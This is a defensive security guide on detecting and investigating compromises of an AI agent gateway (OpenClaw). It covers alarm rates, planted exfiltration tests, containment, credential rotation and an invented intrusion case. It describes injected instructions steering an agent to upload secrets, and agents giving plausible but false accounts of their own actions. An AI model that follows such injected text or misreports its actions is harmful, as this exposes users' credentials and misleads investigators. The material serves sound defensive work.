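These figures can't show which detector is best. A run may include dozens of tool calls, each of which could cause a false alarm. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call would mean a nearly 8% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 20 calls. The *AutoMonitor-Bench* results are even less comparable because they cover answers, code and reasoning, not intrusions into an agent.

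The share of alarms that are correct is even less comparable across studies, since it depends on how many harmful cases the researchers included. The 3.3% false-alarm rate in the table is calculated from the clinic agent's published results. With ten harmful runs among 10,000, the clinic agent's detector would raise about 330 false alarms, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 96.7% to about 3%.

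Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only one tested attackers who adapted to the detector. In the researchers' own experiments, one detector scored an attacked run higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised 12 false alarms for each true one.

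A detector that works well on one set of runs may not work well on another. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. A model-based monitor that hadn't been trained on either benchmark did much better, but more than 90% of its alarms would still be false if 2% of runs were attacks.

Work on OpenClaw itself doesn't yet provide error rates for detecting break-ins. *ClawKeeper* (2026) presents a daily scanner that found an attempt to obtain a private key among 228 logged events, but this is a single case without error rates. *OpenClawBench* (2026) labels anomalies in real OpenClaw sessions, but these are faults in how the agent worked, not break-ins.

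### Testing a detector on the operator's own records

Testing a detector on the gateway's own records is more useful than relying on a published score, especially for estimating false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool results. Their false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%, and one detector gave its highest score to the message "Password updated." With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text on each benchmark, the best detector on one benchmark caught 95% of the injections there but only 2% on another.

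An operator can test a detector in five steps:

1. **Define an alarm.** Decide whether the detector will judge runs or single tool calls, and how high a score must be to count.
2. **Tune on older records.** Use two weeks of runs to adjust the rules and the threshold, then stop changing them.
3. **Measure false alarms on newer records.** Run the detector silently on the next two weeks and read every alarm. At 100 runs a day, 28 false alarms among 1,400 harmless runs would be a rate of 2%.
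4. **Plant harmless tests.** On a copy of the gateway with no real credentials, have the agent read a fake secret and send it to an address that the operator controls. Vary the task, the tools and the point in the run where this happens.
5. **Include difficult harmless work.** Add legitimate runs that use passwords, delete files or contact new people. In the experiments by Abbasi and colleagues, changing only the mix of harmless runs moved the share of real alarms between 3.9% and 11.7%.

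Splitting the records by date is better than splitting them at random, because the newer records will include tasks and tools that the detector hasn't seen. The operator should still read a few unflagged runs, in case the detector missed an intrusion.

Small tests give only rough estimates of a detector's error rates. If a detector catches 15 of 20 planted events, its true detection rate for such events could be between about 50% and 90%. If it raises no false alarms in 300 runs, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. Planted events also cover only attacks the operator thought of, so a real attacker who tries to avoid detection will probably be caught less often.

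The operator should repeat the test after changing the model or adding a tool, since either can alter the detector's error rates.

### Setting a limit on daily alarms

Operators should base their limit on false alarms on the time they have to investigate them. An operator with 20 minutes a day can investigate two alarms at ten minutes each. On a gateway with 100 runs a day, the false-positive rate can therefore be at most about 2%. The tuned system in the Zhang study would produce three times as many false alarms as this limit allows, so the operator would have to narrow the system's scope or raise its threshold, then measure again how many planted events it catches.

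People become less careful as requests for their attention pile up. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer that it compared with these testers, and approving commands in a paid study differs from investigating alarms on one's own gateway. The decline is still a good reason to keep alarms few enough that someone will read each one properly.

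A detector with a daily alarm limit should keep the alarms that exceed it. It can store them on the separate account, where the operator can search them if other evidence of an intrusion appears. A few signals, such as any use of a decoy credential, should bypass the limit.

The detector should also report how many alarms it held back. If that number jumps from 3 to 40 overnight, an upgrade may have changed the agent's behavior, or an intruder may be flooding the queue with false alarms to hide a real one.

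## Investigating a suspected compromise

When an alarm or a review turns up something that nobody can explain, the operator has to limit the harm and find out what happened. These aims can conflict, so it helps to settle the order beforehand:

1. Confirm the alarm.
2. Contain the gateway.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Replace the credentials.
5. Reconstruct the events.
6. Determine how far the intruder got.
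7. Restore or rebuild the gateway.

Two people can overlap some steps, with one revoking keys while the other copies files.

The main US guide to this work is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It covers computer systems in general and omits most technical detail. Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the guide also doesn't assume defenders use AI. A November bulletin, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating the guide as future work. OpenClaw's incident-response page is more specific, but it puts evidence collection last and includes no instruction to copy anything before stopping the gateway.

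### Confirming the alarm

The operator should first find the original log entry behind the alarm and check whether a colleague, an upgrade, a scheduled job or a planned test explains it. This should take minutes. The operator should ask colleagues by phone, not through the gateway's chat channels, and shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what happened.

Complaints from outsiders need the same check. Nelson and colleagues give the example of someone reporting that an organisation's system is attacking theirs. The first sign of a compromised agent gateway may be a customer asking about a strange message.

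*Agent Incident Runbook*, a practitioner's guide, ranks incidents by how much damage they could do, from a harmless failed run up to an exposed secret. If an alarm concerns an exposed secret and has few innocent explanations, as when someone uses a decoy key, the operator should contain the gateway before confirming the alarm.

From this point on, the operator should record every action and its UTC time, on paper or on another machine. Otherwise the operator's own logins and file copies could later look like the intruder's.

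### Stop at once, or copy the memory first?

Stopping the gateway ends the agent's actions, but it also erases the process's memory. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a consultancy, that memory can contain API tokens, session credentials and queued tasks. It may also hold the only remaining copy of malware that has deleted its own files.

A careless shutdown can destroy files too. Tencent Cloud's *OpenClaw Server Security Incident Response and Handling* tells operators to use `docker stop` rather than `docker rm`, which deletes the container and the evidence in it. Many Linux systems empty `/tmp` when they restart, and some OpenClaw installations keep their log there.

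But Nelson and colleagues warn that if defenders deliberately leave an attacker in place, the attacker may use the time to gain more access or break into other systems.

The best tradeoff is often to cut the gateway's network connection, copy its memory and then stop it. The operator should cut the connection at the router or cloud firewall, where an intruder on the host can't undo it. The operator should block traffic in both directions, because a chat bot may collect its messages through an outgoing connection, and a reverse shell uses one too. Tencent Cloud's suggestion to block incoming traffic except from the operator's own address is therefore not enough for an agent gateway. The operator should then check that traffic has stopped, since some firewalls let existing connections continue.

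Without a network, an agent that relies on a remote model can't get its next instruction, but a script that is already running can still delete files. The operator should therefore stop the gateway immediately if something is destroying data, or if the network can't be cut from outside the host. Stolen model use is less of a reason to rush the shutdown, because revoking the key at the provider ends the charges without touching the gateway.

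After copying the memory, the operator should shut the gateway down normally. According to OpenClaw, a normal shutdown usually saves audit rows still in the queue, while an abrupt one can lose them. If the macOS app or another program supervises the gateway, the operator has to stop that program, or it may start the gateway again.

Teams should decide in advance who may take these steps. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has urged faster containment and advance authorisation. Someone who responds to an alarm at night shouldn't need a manager's approval before disconnecting the gateway.

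### What to copy first

The operator should start with whatever will disappear soonest.

| Order | Evidence | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory, running processes and network connections | They vanish when the processes stop |
| 2 | Log files and temporary folders | OpenClaw deletes dated logs after 24 hours, and a restart may empty `/tmp` |
| 3 | The ledger and transcript databases | Scheduled sessions expire after a day by default |
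| 4 | Settings, memory files, plugins, skills and job scripts | Repairs will change them |
| 5 | A snapshot of the whole disk | Continued use can overwrite deleted files |
| 6 | Proxy, chat, cloud and provider records | Each service deletes them on its own schedule |

On Linux, `gcore` followed by a process number copies that process's memory to a file. If a miner is running as a separate program, the operator has to copy its memory separately. The files may contain working keys, so the operator should save them to an encrypted external disk. Saving them on the host could also overwrite deleted evidence.

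The `openclaw audit` command queries the gateway, so exporting the ledger is easiest before the shutdown. After the shutdown, the operator should copy the database files, including any companion `-wal` file, because SQLite may keep the latest changes there. The operator should not restart the old gateway to inspect it, because OpenClaw deletes expired ledger rows at startup.

An investigator can also use the copied ledger database to check whether the agent wrote to a known account, because the database contains the key used to generate the recipient codes. A new installation creates a different key, so nobody can match the old codes to accounts without the old database.

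The operator should hash each copy, store the hashes in the separate account, and work only on duplicates. Nelson and colleagues treat collected data as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution.

Applying OpenClaw's containment settings changes the configuration file, so this step comes after copying the evidence. The changes include setting `gateway.bind` to `loopback`, turning off direct messages on risky channels and removing any `"*"` entry that admits everyone. They matter most if the operator later restarts the same gateway.

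### Which credentials to replace, and in what order

Only revoking a stolen provider key at the provider will stop the thief from using it. Changing the gateway password won't help, because the provider checks the key, not the password. Issuing a new key isn't enough if the old one still works, as the attack on LiteLLM's package showed.

OpenClaw's list starts with the gateway's own login, which makes sense if the gateway has to stay online. Once it has stopped, that login opens nothing, so this order is better:

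| Order | Credentials | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email, cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials that the gateway's account could read | They work elsewhere and may unlock further accounts |
| 2 | Model provider keys | A thief can run up charges by the minute |
| 3 | Bot tokens and WhatsApp logins | A thief can read messages or write as the agent |
| 4 | Gateway token or password, its copies on other machines, and device pairings | They are useless until the gateway restarts |

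The operator should revoke any credential that a thief is already using before revoking the others. If time allows, the operator should export a key's usage records before deleting the key, in case the provider's page stops listing them.

Credentials can be stored in several places. OpenClaw's incident page mentions model keys in SQLite databases, and Tech Jack Solutions lists configuration and `.env` files as places to look for plaintext passwords. Other computers that connect to the gateway have their own copy of its login, in `gateway.remote.token` or `gateway.remote.password`, so the leak may have begun on one of them.

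The operator should make the changes from a machine that the intruder hasn't touched and keep the new credentials off the old host, where an intruder could copy them again. The operator should also check that the old password fails before putting the gateway back into service. According to OpenClaw, a new token or password takes effect without a restart only if the login method stays the same, and one supplied through an environment variable always needs a restart.

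### Joining the records into one timeline

A spreadsheet is enough for most cases. Each row needs the time in UTC, the source record, the run, the session, the credential, the network address and a short description. The operator starts with the alarm and works backwards and forwards in time.

| Records to join | Shared detail | How far to trust the match |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger and transcript | Session and run | Strong |
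| Ledger and chat service | Channel, time and recipient code | Good if the code matches a known account |
| Transcript and host processes | Time and the text of the command | Good if both match |
| Proxy and transcript | Time | Weak alone, because a shared login doesn't identify a person |
| Gateway and provider | Key and time | Strong for the key, weak for who used it |
| Proxy and cloud account | Network address and time | Good, unless many people share the address |

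For example, this command exports two days of ledger entries:

`openclaw audit --after 2026-11-30T00:00:00Z --before 2026-12-02T00:00:00Z --limit 500 --json`

A run identifier can cover several executions. If OpenClaw has kept identity records for more than one of them, `openclaw audit --run <id> --explain` returns `ambiguous` and lists up to 50 candidates. The investigator then has to choose one by its execution identifier.

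The ledger row for an outgoing message marks the end of delivery, so a message delivered after the agent opened a password file may have entered the queue before then. The `--explain` view can show the queueing and sending stages separately if OpenClaw linked them to the execution.

Matching events to tool calls by time alone works only over very short intervals. Suppose a gateway makes 412 tool calls at random moments in a 12-hour day. An unrelated event has about a 4% chance of falling within two seconds of one of them, but about a 68% chance of falling within a minute. A process that started 40 seconds after a tool call may be unrelated to it.

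The timeline should mark which links are inferences. It should also include a row for each gap, such as "no proxy log, 01:00 to 03:00", because a reader may otherwise mistake the gap for a period without activity.

### A stolen login, an injected instruction or a mistake?

The repair depends on the cause. A stolen login requires new credentials, an injected instruction requires limits on what the agent can read and do, and a mistake requires clearer instructions or an approval step. US guidance also separates attacks from mistakes. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) classes prompt injection as an attack on an AI system and puts malfunctions in a separate category. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, counts an action caused by prompt injection as "instructed" and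 distinguishes it from an action the agent takes on its own.

| Question | Stolen login | Injected instruction | Agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the harmful request come from? | A message that the account's owner denies sending | A page, file, quoted message or memory entry | Nowhere: nobody asked for the action |
| Was the connection familiar? | Often not | Usually | Usually |
| What else might have happened? | Changed settings, new devices | The same text in other sessions | Similar errors on similar tasks |
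| What is the best check? | The owner's account by phone, and the login history | The text's position in the transcript, before the action | The same task on a test copy, without outside text |

If the transcript contains suspicious text but its effect is unclear, the operator can run the agent's task 20 times with the text and 20 times without it, on a copy of the gateway that has no real credentials. If the agent takes the harmful action nine times with the text and never without it, the text is very likely the cause. If the agent never takes the action, the text may still be the cause, because a text that triggers the action 14% of the time could fail 20 times in a row, and the provider may have changed the model since the incident.

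Sometimes the records fit more than one explanation. If people share a gateway token, an intruder's request can look identical to a colleague's, and the colleague may not remember sending it or may not want to admit it. An intruder with a valid login could ask the agent to open a page full of hostile instructions, which would make a stolen login look like an injection. If the transcript has expired, the operator can't distinguish an injection from a mistake using the ledger alone. The agent's explanation doesn't help much, since a model can produce a plausible reason for an action that differs from the actual cause. In these cases the operator should list the remaining explanations in the finding and make the repair for each of them.

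### How far the intruder got

The intrusion may have begun before the first harmful event in the timeline, at any point since the operator last had good evidence that the gateway was sound. If a full review on Friday found nothing wrong and the alarm came on Tuesday, the investigation should cover all four days, or longer if Friday's review didn't check the route the intruder used.

Hosts don't normally record who reads a file, so if an intruder could run commands, every secret the gateway's account could read counts as exposed. The finding should list these secrets separately from those that someone is known to have used.

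Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can leave an attacker active and undetected on other systems. The operator should therefore search every agent, every paired device and every machine that shares a credential with the gateway for the same network addresses, recipient codes, file hashes and planted sentences. Any machine with a match needs containment too. If the exposed transcripts contain other people's messages, the operator may have a legal duty to notify those people, depending on the country and the contract.

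### Three verdicts

An investigation should end with one of three verdicts. "The gateway is clean" isn't among them, because no set of records can support it.

**Compromise confirmed.** "Between [time] and [time], someone without authority [action] by means of [route]. The evidence is [records]. It remains unknown whether [gaps]."

To conclude that the gateway was compromised, the operator needs at least one event that no authorised person, ordinary job or mistake by the agent can explain. The event should appear in a record that the intruder couldn't have edited, or in two records from separate systems. The operator doesn't have to identify the intruder. An injected instruction that the agent followed also qualifies, since an outsider controlled the agent's actions.

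When investigators have adequate records and find no compromise, they can report, "We reviewed [records] and found no evidence of compromise between [date] and [date]. [Event] explains the alarm. We could not have detected [types of compromise]."

The records are adequate if they cover every route that the alarm could point to, go back before the earliest plausible start, have no unexplained gaps and were copied off the host before an intruder could change them. The ledger alone can't meet this standard, because OpenClaw can fail to record an event. The alarm also needs a specific explanation, such as a security scanner that tested the decoy key at the minute the alarm went off. If the agent made a mistake, the finding should describe it after this verdict.

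**Inadequate records.** "The available records are not enough to determine whether the gateway was compromised between [date] and [date], because [record] is missing or unreliable. The operator has replaced [credentials] and will [action]."

An inconclusive verdict is right when a necessary log has expired, when its only copy was on a host the intruder may have controlled, or when the alarm is still unexplained. It gives the operator better grounds for action than false reassurance would, even though it often feels like a failure.

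### When to rebuild without proof

An operator should rebuild if an intruder could have run commands on the host and the records can't show what they did there. On a default OpenClaw installation, anyone who controls the agent can run commands, so this includes most stolen gateway logins and many injections. A malicious plugin that has run also justifies a rebuild. A model key that leaked from a colleague's public code doesn't justify one if nothing connects the thief to the gateway. Neither does an ordinary mistake by the agent.

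In doubtful cases, a rough calculation helps decide whether to rebuild. Suppose a rebuild takes six hours of work worth $300, and a hidden intruder could cause $10,000 of damage. Rebuilding is then worthwhile if the chance that an intruder remains is above 3%. Few people could justify a lower estimate after an unexplained alarm and a missing log.

The operator should install the operating system and the current OpenClaw version from scratch, on a new machine or an erased disk, and then add the new credentials. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them and fixing the cause of the incident before resuming normal work. The backup should be older than the earliest possible intrusion. Even then, someone should read the memory and instruction files line by line, because restoring them would also restore any planted sentence. The old transcripts can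 stay in the evidence archive.

Nelson and colleagues reserve hardware replacement for cases involving highly sophisticated intruders whose methods remain partly unknown. Tech Jack Solutions advises checking permissions again seven and 30 days after recovery, in case updates or automated tools have restored access that the operator removed.

### An invented case, from alarm to finding

A two-person design studio runs OpenClaw on a cloud server behind a reverse proxy. Both partners use the same gateway token. At 07:05 UTC on Tuesday 1 December, one of them sees an email alert that someone used a decoy Amazon key during the night.

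She phones her partner, who hasn't tested the key, and they have no scanner that could have done so. At 07:12 she blocks all the server's traffic except her own connection. She revokes the model key at 07:14 and a real Amazon key two minutes later, both from her phone. She then copies the memory, logs and databases, takes a disk snapshot, and shuts the gateway down at 07:42. By 09:00 she has replaced the studio's other credentials.

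That afternoon she builds this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Record | Event | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 16:20 | Public support forum | Her partner posts a screenshot that includes the gateway token | Credential |
| Tue 02:09:48 | Proxy log | 198.51.100.23 connects to the control panel | Address |
| Tue 02:10:31 | Transcript | Run `d27a`: a message asks the agent to upload `~/.aws` and `~/.openclaw` to 203.0.113.40 | Time |
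| Tue 02:10:52 | Ledger and transcript | Run `d27a`: `exec` starts the upload | Run |
| Tue 02:10:53 | Cloud network log | The server begins sending 6.4 MB to 203.0.113.40 | Time and address |
| Tue 02:14:31 | CloudTrail | 198.51.100.23 tests the decoy key | Credential and address |
| Tue 02:16 to 07:14 | Provider's usage records | 198.51.100.23 uses 3.2 million tokens with the studio's model key | Credential and address |
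| Tue 02:26 | Email | The decoy alarm arrives | Credential |

The message contained the upload request, which rules out a mistake by the agent. The message came through the control panel, and neither the earlier conversation nor the memory files mention the destination, so an injection is very unlikely. OpenClaw lists the run as `unattributed`, but the address belongs to a hosting company that neither partner uses. Someone then used the stolen keys from the same address.

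The proxy log contains no other unfamiliar connection after the screenshot appeared. CloudTrail shows no use of the real Amazon key. But the studio never turned on process records, so she can't tell whether the intruder left anything on the server. She writes:

> The compromise is confirmed. At 02:09 UTC on 1 December 2026, an unauthorized person connected to the gateway with its shared token. They had the agent upload two folders containing all the gateway's credentials and transcripts, and they used the studio's model key until 07:14. The proxy, transcript, cloud and provider records agree on this. The token probably came from a screenshot posted on 30 November, but no record proves it. The studio has no process records for the server, so it cannot rule out that the intruder left software there. It has replaced every credential in both folders and will rebuild the gateway on a new server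 by 3 December. It will also notify the nine clients whose messages were in the transcripts. Each partner will have a separate login, and decoy alarms will ring a phone, because the alarm in this incident went unread for more than four and a half hours.
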